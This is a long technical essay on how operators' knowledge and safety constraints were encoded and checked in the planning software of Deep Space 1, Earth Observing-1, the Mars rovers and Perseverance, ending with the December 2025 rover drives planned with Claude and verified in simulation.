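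The team wrote a correction, but the project declined to send it to the spacecraft because there had been too little time to test it. Instead, the team worked overnight to design a six-hour scenario covering the remaining objectives. The project judged that the deadlock was unlikely to recur in so short a run, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. During the run on Friday, a lost message left the Remote Agent with the wrong state recorded for the ion engine. This was harmless, and the team already knew that the software was vulnerable to lost messages. Nayak and colleagues report that the two runs together met all the objectives, including planning on board and replanning after a simulated failure. This was an important demonstration of onboard planning, but the software was in control for less than two days in total, in scenarios designed to avoid several known problems.

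### Letting operators write the model

After the flight, Bernard and colleagues concluded that it would be better for spacecraft experts to write the models themselves, in a simpler language. JPL had already designed another planning system, ASPEN, to remove the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck by letting operations staff describe a spacecraft in familiar terms, even if they knew almost nothing about how the planner searches. Staff could also edit the finished plans by hand. One person with an operations background and no expertise in artificial intelligence built ASPEN models for two missions, including EO-1.

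On Deep Space 1, a modeller had to learn each constraint from an engineer, and might misunderstand it or never hear about it. Having operators write the model removes this source of error because they can encode constraints directly. They are also more likely to notice when a plan looks wrong. If an operator moves an activity in a finished plan, the change may point to a missing constraint, but someone has to ask why she moved it and add the reason to the model.

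But an operator can write down only what she recognises as a constraint. The operator who waits forty seconds before opening a cover will leave the wait out of the model if she thinks of it as a habit. If she isn't sure, she may include it as a firm limit and make the mission lose observing time unnecessarily. She will also know some subsystems much better than others, so the model may lack what her colleagues know. The two successfully built models show that someone without planning expertise could use the language, but they don't show how much was left out.

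ASPEN would also have done little to help with the camera restriction. Before launch, operators had no experience of flying Deep Space 1, and by March 1999 the team knew about the restriction but lacked the time to retest a changed model. An easier modelling language shortens testing only if it also makes the effects of a change easier to predict. Bernard and colleagues found that even small changes needed laborious checking, because parts of the model could interact in unexpected ways. A modeller who knows little about how the planner searches may be less likely to foresee such interactions.

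When operators write the model themselves, fewer constraints are therefore lost between the expert and the modeller, but the model still lacks those that the expert doesn't notice or hasn't yet learned. More than twenty years later, JPL was still working on how ground teams should supply knowledge to autonomous spacecraft. *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) describes its framework as an ongoing effort.

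## Earth Observing-1: finding missing constraints by comparing command sequences

EO-1 launched in November 2000, and its onboard planner took its first science image in January 2004. Until then, operators had planned the satellite's work from the ground. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment team, which modelled EO-1 for the planner, could therefore question people who had flown the satellite and look up the commands they had sent. Before launch, Deep Space 1's modellers had no such people or commands to consult.

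The team first wrote its software for TechSat-21, an Air Force mission, and moved to EO-1 when TechSat-21's launch became uncertain. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* that about 200,000 of the planner's 223,000 lines of code came from the earlier project, but that the team had to redo all the modelling. They also say that EO-1 could accept more risk than a newly launched spacecraft because it had already finished its main mission.

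### Building the model from documents and reviews

The modellers added goals one kind at a time, first instrument calibrations, then images, downlinks and turns. For each goal, they worked out the necessary activities from operations documents, engineering reports and records of earlier images. Then they searched written sources for constraints on those activities.

The formal operations procedures supplied limits that a modeller could encode directly, such as a maximum of 19 minutes of continuous operation for the Hyperion imager and 60 minutes for the Advanced Land Imager. The operators' spreadsheets gave the timing between activities. For example, many downlink activities start at a set time relative to when a ground station gains or loses the satellite's signal. The lists of fault monitors showed which conditions to avoid.

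Cichy and colleagues write that the table-top review by experienced engineers and operators then verified that the models contained no incorrect parameters or assumptions. This claim was too strong, because operating the satellite later revealed several. A reviewer can check a printed "19" against the procedure, but she will notice a missing constraint only if she thinks of it herself while reading about something else.

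Specialists in each subsystem, such as the recorder, the power system and attitude control, also studied a description of the software and the commands it could send. They listed the ways it might harm the satellite and proposed safeguards for each. Because they started from possible damage rather than existing rules, they could find a constraint that no document stated, if one of them foresaw the damage. Tran and colleagues report that the team implemented every safeguard that took reasonable effort.

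The team deliberately left some constraints out of the model. EO-1 had three reaction wheels instead of four, which made managing their momentum complicated, so the ground team kept that job. NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes this as one of a few exceptions. Ground software also calculated when the satellite would pass over each target, and the planner worked from an uploaded table of those times.

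### Comparing the planner's commands with the operators'

To find constraints that the documents and reviews had not revealed, the modellers gave the planner old science requests, chosen to represent a range of flight situations. They compared each command sequence the planner produced with the one the ground team had sent to EO-1 for the same request, and investigated any significant difference. If two commands appeared in a different order, the model might be missing a dependency between them.

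Tran's *ASE EO-1 Demo* lists the preparations for an image: adjust the reaction wheels, turn to the target, prepare the instruments' power, start the recorder, and start the imagers. Suppose that the ground team always starts the recorder before the imagers, but the planning model doesn't require this order. The planner may then start the imagers first and lose the opening seconds of data. A modeller who notices the reversal asks an operator why the recorder goes first, then adds the constraint.

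The operator might never have mentioned this rule in an interview, because it seems obvious to her. The comparison can reveal it even if she doesn't think of it. Her old commands follow the rule, and the planner breaks it because it is missing from the model. She then has to answer a question about two particular commands, which is much easier than listing everything she knows about taking images. Staff from several parts of operations, including attitude control, science and the instruments, reviewed the comparisons, so one person might understand a difference that another couldn't explain.

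The modellers also compared the effects of commands, using telemetry from the EO-1 team, the measurements that the satellite had sent back while executing the old sequences. They matched each command to the changes that followed it, which gave the exact timing, and compared these changes with their software's predictions. They could also play the telemetry back into a ground copy of the software, so that it reacted to what had happened on board instead of to simulated data. After several rounds of comparison and correction, they had a model consistent with the records.

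Comparing only the order of commands would miss a rule like the operator's forty-second wait before opening a cover, because both sequences would switch on the heater and then open the cover. To find such a rule, the modellers also have to compare the times and decide how large a difference is worth asking about.

A missing constraint also stays hidden if the planner happens to obey it. Suppose the model leaves the order of two commands open and the planner chooses at random. The chance that it matches the operators' order on ten requests in a row is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. But if the planner always puts the two commands in the same order, the modellers learn no more from ten requests than from one. The comparison would be more likely to reveal the missing constraint if the planner shuffled any commands that the model leaves unordered.

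It is hard to judge how well the method worked on EO-1, because Cichy and colleagues say that differences pointed to potential problems but don't report how many constraints they found this way or how many differences indicated no problem. At least one false constraint went undetected, the one on the transceiver's readings that stopped a downlink in July 2004. Playing back telemetry from a real downlink could in principle have exposed it, because the readings before switch-on would have failed the test.

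### Habits, and situations missing from the archive

Some differences come from habit. An operator may always send two commands in the same order because she copied them from an older file, although either order would work. By August 2004 EO-1 had collected more than 5,000 science observations. If operators built the command sequences for these observations from one template, an order that appears in all of them is little more evidence of a constraint than the same order in a single sequence.

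If someone remembers why the order matters, or knows that it doesn't, the modellers can settle the question. Otherwise, they have to choose between encoding what may be only a habit, which could waste observing time for years, and ignoring what may be a real constraint, which could damage an instrument. When following the order takes little extra time, it makes sense to encode it and mark it as unexplained, so that somebody can test it later.

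Comparing command sequences can't reveal a habit that the modellers have already copied, because the planner's sequences then match the operators'. EO-1's operators returned the satellite to pointing straight down after taking an image, and the model did the same. The later upgrade showed how much observing time this wasted.

The archive also cannot supply constraints for situations that the operators never met or always avoided. The planner's main purpose was to create such situations. On 7 May 2004 it detected increased heat at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, dropped a planned image of Stromboli, and photographed Erebus again about six hours later. The same response would have taken 12 to 26 days under the old process. A constraint that matters only when plans change at a few hours' notice would probably not appear in sequences prepared a week or more ahead.

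The new software also sent commands by a different route. Operators' commands had come from the main processor, while the planner's came from a second processor attached to the recorder. In early flight tests, the instruments received the planner's commands several seconds late, which was serious because an image lasted eight seconds. The delay had not appeared on the ground testbeds, which had no instruments. It may not have appeared in the old telemetry either, because the commands recorded there had come from the main processor. The team corrected the timing by sending the commands earlier.

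### Four safeguards against overheating

For each hazard that the specialists identified, the team tried to put a safeguard at every level of the system. The aim was that if one level failed, another would still protect the satellite. Take the risk that an instrument overheats because it stays on too long:

| Level | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Operations team | For each command that turns the instrument on, find the command that turns it off and check that the time between them is within the limit |
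| CASPER, the planner | Plan the on and off commands together, no further apart than the limit |
| SCL, which executes the plan | Time how long the instrument has been on, and turn it off if it exceeds the limit |
| Fault protection | Shut the instrument down if it has been on too long |

These levels protect against different failures. If CASPER plans the off command correctly but the command gets lost, SCL's timer can still act. If SCL crashes, fault protection remains. In *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005) add that CASPER and SCL ran only on the recorder's processor, so a crash there would not stop the spacecraft's main processor.

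The levels give much less protection if the limit is wrong. Suppose Hyperion could safely run for 19 minutes in most conditions but for only 15 after a recent image. The operators, CASPER and SCL would all use the 19-minute limit, so they would all accept an 18-minute run even after a recent image. Fault protection might catch the overheating, because Tran and colleagues describe it as monitoring Hyperion's temperature and starting a shutdown when that gets too high. This check wouldn't depend on the written limit. A hazard that no sensor measures may have no such backup.

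SCL was designed to check the satellite's state before each command, confirm that the command had arrived, and check again once it should have taken effect. Measurements did not always reach SCL quickly enough, so the team removed several checks from commands that had to run at a precise time. NASA JPL acknowledges that without those checks SCL could no longer ensure that a command was safe and simply issued it, much as the original flight software would have done.

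### Checks generated from the planner's model

The program that turned parts of CASPER's model into SCL checks could translate three types of constraint. If an activity used a resource, SCL checked that enough of it was available. If an activity required a certain state, SCL checked for that state. If the model specified an order for activities, SCL ran them in that order.

The recorder's limit of 63 files is an example of how CASPER's model is translated into SCL code. In the model, starting a recording reserves the number of new files the image needs. The generated SCL code adds that number to the files already on the recorder and does not start the recording if the total exceeds 63. This check protects against an outdated plan. The plan might have been based on ten files being on the recorder, but an extra recording could have left 60 by the time the command was due.

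The generated check cannot catch a mistake in the model, because it contains the same mistake. If a modeller had typed 73 instead of 63, CASPER would have planned for ten files too many and SCL would have allowed them.

In the printed entry for calibrating Hyperion, the comment calls for an open cover, but the constraint requires "closed". The SCL script generated from this entry has an equivalent comment, and its check also requires "closed", so the value passed through unchanged.

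### Testing the models

Cichy and colleagues set out to show that CASPER's plans agreed with both models, that SCL never broke a constraint, and that the models included every constraint needed for safety. Only the third claim is about missing constraints, and it was the hardest to test.

Each test covered seven days of operations. The team described a test by 36 parameters, such as the recorder's state, the length of an image and the time of the next ground contact. Even with one normal and one faulty value for each, there are 2^36 combinations, or more than 68 billion. At two hours a run, one computer would need nearly 16 million years to run them all. NASA JPL's report gives the number of parameters as 38, which would mean four times as many combinations.

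The team therefore began with a standard scenario and varied it. It chose five values for each of the 38 parameters: the normal one, the two ends of the acceptable range, and an extreme on either side. Changing one parameter at a time takes 38 × 4 + 1 = 153 tests. There are 17,575 possible pairs of values from different parameters, 25 for each of the 703 pairs of parameters. Each test covers 703 of these, so the team planned to cover them all with under 100 carefully chosen tests. Other tests drew values at random, mostly from the normal and acceptable ranges, or changed the satellite's state unexpectedly during a run.

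The standard scenario came from the model reviews and followed the operators' usual pattern. It included at most five images before a downlink, because that was all the recorder could hold, and the recorder was almost always cleared right after the downlink. This kept the tests realistic but concentrated them on situations the operators already knew.

In the first six months, the team simulated more than six years of autonomous operations. But most of these runs took place on ordinary workstations, where a simulator checked the activities against the constraints in CASPER's own model. Those workstation runs would not have revealed a constraint missing from the model, however long they lasted.

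As a further safeguard, the team built a safety monitor that checked the actual commands for violations. Its developers worked without knowledge of the CASPER and SCL models, so they were unlikely to repeat a coding mistake in either. But they used the list of constraints from the safety and model reviews, so the monitor would not check for any constraint the reviewers had overlooked.

A separate simulator called Virtual Satellite probably offered the best chance of finding an omission on the ground, since it represented systems and resources that neither CASPER nor SCL modelled. It ran on the flight testbeds, which were few and could not run faster than real time. A new software version had to run without an identified failure for a simulated year on the workstations, but only for a week on the flight testbeds, before the team cleared it for flight.

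### What went wrong in flight

In the 22 months to July 2005, the software had about 25 anomalies, four of which lost scenes. NASA JPL describes 14 of them in detail, and Tran and colleagues describe one more. The table sorts these 15 by whether a constraint was missing and, if so, whether it belonged in the planner's model or somewhere else, such as the ground procedures. The sorting is partly a matter of judgement. For example, the April 2004 buffer overrun could equally count as an ordinary software bug.

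| Date | What went wrong | Kind | Response | Later fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Sep 2003 | Command to the Advanced Land Imager had a required field set wrongly | Missing constraint, outside the model | Imager rejected the command | Corrected the software and the simulator |
| 19 Nov 2003 | New software kept a critical memory task from running every eight seconds | Missing constraint, outside the model | Processor restarted, and a fault monitor switched the recorder off | Stopped treating the task as critical |
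| 1 Apr 2004 | Bug in the flight software's time code made a finished processing step look like a failure | Other software fault | SCL blocked one later step and CASPER deleted another | Proposed checking several records |
| 7 Apr 2004 | Planner's many commands overran a buffer | Missing constraint, outside the model | Processor restarted; software down for several days | Lesson: test with ground commands as used in flight |
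| July 2004 | SCL required correct transceiver readings before switch-on | False constraint | SCL refused to start the downlink | Deleted the constraint |
| 11 Aug 2004 | Recorder stopped before the instruments did | Missing constraint, in the model | SCL let the command through | Scheduled the stop later |
| 15 Nov 2004 | Two upload procedures used different memory addresses | Wrong parameter | CASPER went back to its current plan | Combined the procedures and generated them automatically |
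| 1 Dec 2004 | Upload came too late for an activity that a scene needed | Missing constraint, outside the model | CASPER removed the scene | Gave each upload a deadline |
| 6 Dec 2004 | Two scenes had the same recorder file number | Missing constraint, in the model | Recorder and SCL reported errors | Ground script now checks for duplicates |
| 31 Jan 2005 | Model did not allow for operators switching on the transceiver by hand | False constraint | CASPER deleted the next ground contact | Deleted the constraint |
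| 7 Feb 2005 | Image-analysis program wrote to the wrong memory location | Wrong parameter | Software crashed | Corrected the location |
| 21 Feb 2005 | CASPER mishandled two overlapping scenes | Scheduling fault | CASPER kept deleting scenes; 11 lost | Patched the scheduling software |
| 26 Feb 2005 | Busy processor delayed confirmation that a cover had closed | Other software fault | SCL sent the command again | Proposed checking several records |
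| 2 May 2005 | Ground software deleted a file while CASPER was reading it | Missing constraint, outside the model | CASPER stopped running | Changed the ground procedure |
| 19 Jun 2005 | CASPER mishandled two overlapping scenes and left the covers open | Scheduling fault | SCL closed the covers before turning | Patched the scheduling software |

NASA JPL calls modelling errors the most common type overall, but gives that label to only five of its 14 detailed cases. Two of the five were false constraints, and the team fixed another two by changing the scheduling software. The remaining case, the recorder fault of August 2004, is the only one in which the planner's model lacked a constraint.

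That fault closely resembles the forty-second wait. After an image, the instruments should stop before the recorder does. SCL had a rule against stopping the recorder while the instruments were still collecting data, but CASPER had scheduled the two stop commands so close together that SCL's record of the instruments' state did not update in time. The model needed to specify a minimum gap between the commands as well as their order. The team found the error when they noticed that the commands from a calibration departed from the normal sequence. This was the same comparison method, applied after the flight instead of before it.

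NASA JPL attributes the duplicate file numbers of December 2004 to the operators, who assigned the numbers by hand. The planner's model also had no rule requiring each number to be unique until someone cleared the recorder. Expressing that rule would have required an extra software module, which the team had left off the satellite to save memory and reduce risk.

Three of the other missing constraints were limits in EO-1's existing software that earlier use had not exposed. For example, the recorder's processor had never needed to send many commands, so nobody had needed to know how many its buffer could hold. These limits were not part of anyone's operating practice, and the operators' old sequences could not have revealed them.

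The false constraint of January 2005 shows a different gap in the archive. Operators had manually started an unscheduled ground contact, which switched the transceiver on. CASPER had planned to switch it on for the next contact, but its model allowed this only if the transceiver was off, so it deleted that contact to resolve the conflict. The operators later switched the transceiver off again, but CASPER did not restore the contact because its scheduled time was too close. Chien and colleagues explain that the software registered manual commands as unexplained changes in the satellite. The old sequences contained no examples of this because operators were not sharing control with a planner when they wrote them.

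The two scheduling faults came closest to the hazards the specialists had worried about. In June 2005, CASPER opened the instrument covers without a matching command to close them, and later ordered a turn back towards the Earth. SCL had a constraint against turning with the covers open, so it closed them before allowing the turn. The constraint worked because the specialists had already identified exposure to the sun as a hazard.

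Some fixes for missing constraints were made outside the planner's model. After December 2004, the check for duplicate file numbers was in the script that converted the ground team's daily report into goals for CASPER. Anyone who later replaced that script, or sent goals to the satellite by another route, would have had to know that the script also enforced this constraint.

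## Mars rovers: knowledge left with the human planners

EO-1's modellers tried to give their planner everything the operators knew, because it would work without them. The developers of MAPGEN, the planning software for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, expected much of that knowledge to stay with people. A person used MAPGEN to build each day's plan, and scientists and engineers had to approve the plan at a meeting before anyone turned it into commands.

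The two rovers landed in January 2004. Their operations team wrote a new plan for each rover every sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes, and had 19.5 hours to do all the work on the ground. The scientists studied the latest data and asked for more observations than the rover could make, so that no time or energy would be wasted. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner, or TAP, then combined their requests with the engineers' and used MAPGEN to build a detailed schedule.

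### Three kinds of constraint

MAPGEN joined two existing programs. APGEN, from JPL, displayed and edited plans. It could report that a plan broke a rule but could not help repair it. EUROPA, from NASA's Ames Research Center, reasoned about constraints and enforced them while the TAP worked. If the rover had to take a picture between 10:10 and 10:30, the TAP could not drag that activity past 10:30. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues describe this active enforcement as one of the main things EUROPA added.

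The constraints on an activity's timing had three sources. Some belonged to the domain model and applied every sol. For example, any drive required the onboard computer to be on, and a flight rule forbade moving the arm while the rover was driving. Others captured what the scientists wanted from particular observations, such as measurements of atmospheric opacity at least 30 minutes apart, or a drive to a certain rock that finished before 13:30. The modellers could not foresee these daily constraints, so they built a separate tool, the Constraint Editor, for entering them each sol.

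MAPGEN's search added the remaining constraints. The rule about the arm and the wheels allows either activity to go first, but the software has to pick an order to produce a schedule. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues call such choices expedient constraints in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*. The choices are arbitrary, but MAPGEN enforced them like the other constraints until something changed them.

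Suppose a one-hour arm measurement and a 90-minute drive must fit between 10:00 and 13:30, and the search puts the measurement first. The measurement can then start at any time from 10:00 to 11:00, and the drive from 11:00 to 12:00. If the TAP drags the measurement from 10:00 to 10:30, MAPGEN moves the drive from 11:00 to 11:30. She cannot drag the measurement past 11:00, even though it could also follow the drive. For such cases the developers provided a "super-move", which relaxed the arbitrary orderings until she had placed the activity.

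The finished timeline didn't show where an ordering came from. EO-1's modellers looked for unwritten constraints in old command sequences. Anyone who later did the same with old MAPGEN plans would find many orderings that MAPGEN's search algorithm had produced for convenience.

Daily constraints also let people quickly add knowledge that the model lacked. If an engineer remembered that an instrument had to sit idle between two measurements, the TAP could enter a minimum gap that same sol. But the gap would apply only to those two measurements, so somebody would have to remember it again the next time. Changing MAPGEN itself was harder. Bresina and colleagues noticed several shortcomings during the mission but often could not fix them at the time, because the issue was complex or the project restricted changes to its software.

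### Why TAPs rarely used "plan all"

The "plan all" command used search to build the whole plan, trying to fit in as much science as possible. To keep the TAP from waiting too long, MAPGEN limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority and left out any activity that exceeded its limit. The plans were close to optimal by the measure the command used, the number of observations.

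TAPs still rarely used "plan all". Its plans had no intuitive structure, so a TAP struggled to explain them at the approval meeting. They also tended to be worse in ways that neither the domain model nor the priorities captured. TAPs preferred to select a few requests, have MAPGEN fit them into the existing plan, and check the result before adding more. They could also place a single activity near a time of their choice. Bresina and colleagues report that adding requests in batches led to much the same plan as "plan all", but the TAP understood it because she had watched it being built.

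The developers judged it infeasible to encode everything that makes a plan good. Scientists had preferences about when to make observations and which cuts would do the least harm when energy ran short. Other criteria applied to the whole plan, such as an acceptable pattern of resource use over the sol, or how hard it would be to turn the plan into command sequences.

Users could not express even simple preferences in the available language. A scientist could require three atmospheric images to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. Images exactly 30 minutes apart satisfied the constraint as well as any others. A TAP could imitate a preference by tightening the limits and trying again, but this took too long. The developers later extended the Constraint Editor to let users state preferences about times and spacing.

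A richer language helps only with preferences that people can state, and David Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, argues that rover scientists often couldn't state theirs at the start. They worked them out by examining possible plans and objecting to parts of them. Smith expected direct questions to be slow and to annoy the scientists, partly because they might be unaware of some preferences. He proposed using the automated planner earlier, to generate several quite different plans for the scientists to criticise. Builders of expert systems had relied on much the same effect when they showed specialists wrong answers that reminded them of exceptions.

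TAPs also needed to know why an activity would not fit into the MAPGEN plan. The software could produce a minimal set of conflicting constraints, but during planning this set could contain hundreds of them, and only the developers used it to diagnose conflicts. They later found ways to shorten typical examples about tenfold. Without a readable explanation, a TAP could not easily tell whether the obstacle was a flight rule, a scientist's request, or an arbitrary ordering from an hour before. A false constraint in the model could have gone unnoticed for the same reason.

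### The approval meeting

The TAP presented the finished plan to scientists and mission specialists, who criticised it and ideally accepted it, perhaps after minor changes. The TAP had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on its validity.

This meeting let people apply knowledge they had never put into the model. A thermal engineer who would not have thought to list a certain limit might still notice that a plan was about to exceed it. Specialists also had an earlier chance to do this, at the meetings where the scientists chose their goals. Smith writes that these meetings took place each Martian night during the first year, and that the engineers present included experts on individual instruments, driving, the arm, temperature, power and communications.

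The protection depended on who attended and how much they could absorb in the time available. In early trials, users found fully automatic plans too difficult to analyse under time pressure. A plan that a TAP had built in small steps was easier to criticise and probably resembled earlier plans more closely. If so, it was less likely to contain new combinations of activities, whether dangerous or useful.

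An objection raised at the meeting changed only that sol's plan. Unless someone told the modellers about it, MAPGEN could produce a plan with the same problem the following week, when a different specialist might be at the meeting.

### Preferences or safety constraints?

The MAPGEN papers give many examples of preferences missing from the model, but they report no missing safety constraint, whether a specialist caught it at the approval meeting or it led to trouble on Mars.

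This is weak evidence that there were none. The developers were writing about how people and software share the work of planning, not about whether their model was complete, and they don't list the objections raised. If a specialist had asked for more time between two activities because a motor might overheat, that would have been one more minor change. Minutes of the meetings would help settle this, as would reports of anomalies caused by plans that MAPGEN had considered valid, but the papers include neither.

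Some of the preferences they mention affect safety. Plans could not let the rover's battery fall below a minimum charge, and users also preferred to end the sol above some higher level. A plan that ended just above the minimum would be valid, but it would leave less energy in reserve if something went wrong overnight. Similarly, a plan that is hard to turn into command sequences gives people more chances to make a mistake. The operators may have treated a safety margin as a matter of taste, or the developers may have classed it as a preference because their model could represent only hard limits.

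### Plans that break rules on purpose

MAPGEN always kept the underlying plan consistent with its constraints because EUROPA could not compute the consequences of changing a plan that already contained a violation. Bresina and colleagues report that users sometimes wanted to work temporarily with plans that broke a rule.

The paper doesn't give their reasons, but some are easy to imagine. People rearranging a crowded schedule by hand often put two things in the same slot temporarily while they make room. A TAP might also want to see how much science a rule was preventing, or to plan for a sol on which the project had granted a waiver. The super-move didn't help with any of this because it relaxed only the arbitrary orderings, not the flight rules.

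The developers considered two solutions. One was to isolate the inconsistent part of the plan so that the software could keep reasoning about the rest. The other was to let users switch individual constraints and rules off and on. They designed this for MAPGEN but never had a chance to build it.

Such a switch would have been useful, because MAPGEN had no other way to represent an exception that its users knew to be legitimate. It would also have been somewhat dangerous. If a TAP turned off the rule about the arm and forgot to turn it on again, MAPGEN would accept plans it had been built to prevent, with no visible sign that the rule was off. A safer version would display every disabled rule at the approval meeting and restore them all for the next sol.

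### What Perseverance's planner may decide

*Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) describes how lessons from MAPGEN, which was still in daily use, had shaped MSLICE, the planning tool for the next rover, Curiosity. Onboard planning came later. According to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), JPL engineers proposed putting the CASPER planner on Spirit and Opportunity in 2007 but did not get approval. Curiosity's designers also considered an onboard scheduler but left it out.

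Perseverance landed in February 2021 and at first followed fixed schedules from the ground. In October 2023 an onboard planner took over its daily schedule. By December 2025 the rover had used it to carry out more than 400 plans covering over 700 sols and to drive more than 20 kilometres, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026).

People still decide what the rover should do and when each activity may happen. The planner chooses times within those limits and changes them as the sol unfolds. In *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, Gaines (2025) describes its authority and the software around it:

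| Matter | What the onboard planner may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Science and driving | Start, delay or abort activities, and drop those that no longer fit | Change the command sequences that carry them out |
| Optional activities | Run them if time and energy allow | Add activities that nobody on the ground requested |
| Sleep and waking | Schedule both to save energy | Sleep through a communication window |
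| Heating | Begin earlier or later, depending on measured temperatures | Use a device outside the temperature limits that the thermal software enforces |
| Communication | Look up the times of the windows | Move or cancel them |

The planner's model includes limits on peak power and battery charge, and rules about which activities depend on others or need the same equipment. The planner places activities one at a time in order of priority and never reconsiders an earlier choice. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, call it a "priority-first non backtracking scheduler". This method reduces the work for a slow computer that also runs about 90 other software tasks. It also means the planner does not search hard for the highest-scoring plan, so it is less likely than a true optimiser to produce a plan that exploits a gap in its model.

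The planner runs on top of the same protections that guard the rover against human command errors, including checks for conflicting activities and monitors for power and temperature. The developers added monitors for the battery and for errors in the plan.

### Checks on the ground

Perseverance has about 800 flight rules. Around the time of landing, software checked about 60 of them. Hazelrig and colleagues describe the rest of the checking as heavily manual, with each team responsible for its own, and say that some of the rules were "hastily written". These figures date from before the onboard planner took control, but they show how much the mission relied on people to check even its written constraints.

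Before sending a plan, the team runs it through a simulator that contains a copy of the flight software. The engineers originally intended to simulate every way the sol might turn out and remove the bad outcomes, but they settled for simulating the most likely one and reacting to real problems. The real sol can differ from the simulation because the onboard planner revises its schedule about 16 times in an average sol, and has done so as many as 55 times. The team accepts this partly because the limits it sets on complexity and simultaneous activities leave the planner few ways to behave unexpectedly.

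Some of those limits are promises about how people will operate the rover. Hazelrig and colleagues call such constraints "cheat codes". They explain that heating the wheels' motors becomes a much simpler problem if the team promises not to "blind drive" (drive without using the cameras to look for hazards) at midnight. The team also uses most of the cameras during daylight, which removes many more combinations.

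A promise like this is an operating constraint that the model depends on but may not contain. Hazelrig and colleagues do not say whether the software would reject a midnight drive. If it would not, a future team that needed to drive at night could write a plan that the heating model was not meant to handle. The people who made the promise would know to object, if they were still working on the mission.

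The ground tools also hold some energy in reserve. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, notes that the team may not plan drives that take the battery below 40 per cent. The ground's predictions are pessimistic, so the rover usually has energy left over. To use it, the team marks some activities as optional and leaves them out of the energy calculation. The plan then passes the ground check even if the predicted energy would not cover everything in it, and the onboard planner has to drop any activities the rover lacks the energy to run. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, informally analysed more than 300 sols and found that 96 per cent of the optional activities ran.

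### Constraints that surfaced on Perseverance

Before the planner took over, a working group listed everything operators could do under the old system and looked for cases the new one could not handle. One case involved the small arm that handles rock samples inside the rover. Switching the arm's heater on or off puts extra mechanical load on the arm, which can upset its force sensor, trip fault protection or damage hardware. The rover therefore has to stay awake through several activities in a row. The planner would normally let it sleep between them to save energy, so the team had to force it to stay awake. This constraint was already on record because an engineer had filed a problem report about the heater, but the planner's general approach to saving energy would have violated it.

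SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds, also needed special treatment because its permitted temperature range is narrow. Waldram says it does not tolerate the flexible heating the planner relies on. Gaines and Chien nevertheless report that its measurements improved under the new system. The old schedules had often heated it past its ideal temperature as a precaution, whereas the planner can start heating later when the sol is warmer than predicted.

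Other constraints had gone unnoticed because the old schedules satisfied them automatically. Each activity used to have spare time built into its slot. The new system removed most of that time, and activities began to interfere with each other. Suppose a set of images should finish at 11:45 and a drive must start by noon. If the images take 20 minutes too long, the drive cannot begin until 12:05, and the planner drops it. The old system would have given the images a longer slot, so nobody had needed a rule to stop them in time for the drive. Now the team has to set a cutoff.

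Heating caused a similar problem, again risking a lost activity rather than damage to the rover. If an activity needed more warming than expected, its start could slip until it no longer fitted its permitted window. Operators at first dealt with this by hand, which was tedious and hard to teach consistently. The planning tool now finds heated activities with less than 15 minutes of flexibility and adds a dummy activity 20 minutes earlier, which uses some energy but wakes the rover and starts the heating sooner.

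Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report that the team completed 182 test cases and filed 59 problem reports during testing. Some of this testing took place after the planner had entered service. The testers also converted plans from about 500 sols of earlier operations into the new format, and dropped randomised testing because they had these to use. The plans were realistic, but like EO-1's old command sequences, they contained only combinations that operators had been willing to fly, and they all had the spare time of earlier operations.

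From October 2023 to early 2025, the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, 25 of which involved the new system. Waldram lists several causes, including inconsistent power models and an "incorrect encoding of parallelism in ground model", meaning the model was wrong about which activities could run at the same time. Of the problems in the published accounts, this is the closest to a missing safety constraint. But Waldram does not say whether the model allowed a forbidden combination or forbade a harmless one, and only the first would be dangerous. Far more of the problems were caught on the ground than on Mars, and none led the team to abandon the planner.

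The software now also contains limits that the operators do not know about. Hazelrig and colleagues say the developers had to work around hardware and software limitations in the rover's heating, which reduced the margins in ways users could not see. To an operator, the rover sometimes seems to disobey the laws of physics. An experienced reviewer cannot easily object to a plan without knowing how the software will heat the rover while carrying it out.

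Perseverance's planning tool has a manual override, similar to the switch that MAPGEN never got. Hazelrig and colleagues give an example of its use. The mission had again allowed one of the rover's cameras to take pictures during certain radio contacts, but the automated constraints would not reflect the change for another month or two. Users overrode them by hand in the meantime, and had to know to follow the mission's current rule instead of the one in the model.

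### The drives planned with Claude

The onboard planner decides when a drive begins, but human drivers choose the route. They study images of the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover's navigation software steers around obstacles between them. For two drives in December 2025, JPL had an AI model choose the waypoints instead. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

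The model was Claude, made by Anthropic. It analysed orbital images and terrain slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's special-purpose language.

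JPL's engineers first gave Claude what Anthropic describes as the data and experience they had gained from years of driving the rover. Neither organisation has published a list of this material, so it is unclear how much of it was flight rules, old routes or advice from the drivers. It could well have included informal knowledge that would never fit into a conventional domain model, because a language model can use a driver's remark about soft sand without anyone formalising it. But such a system has no list of constraints that engineers can check for omissions, and including a remark in the input does not guarantee that Claude took account of it.

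The engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software, and Anthropic says it also predicted the rover's position and any hazards on the way. A simulation can find a hazard only if its terrain map and rover model include it.

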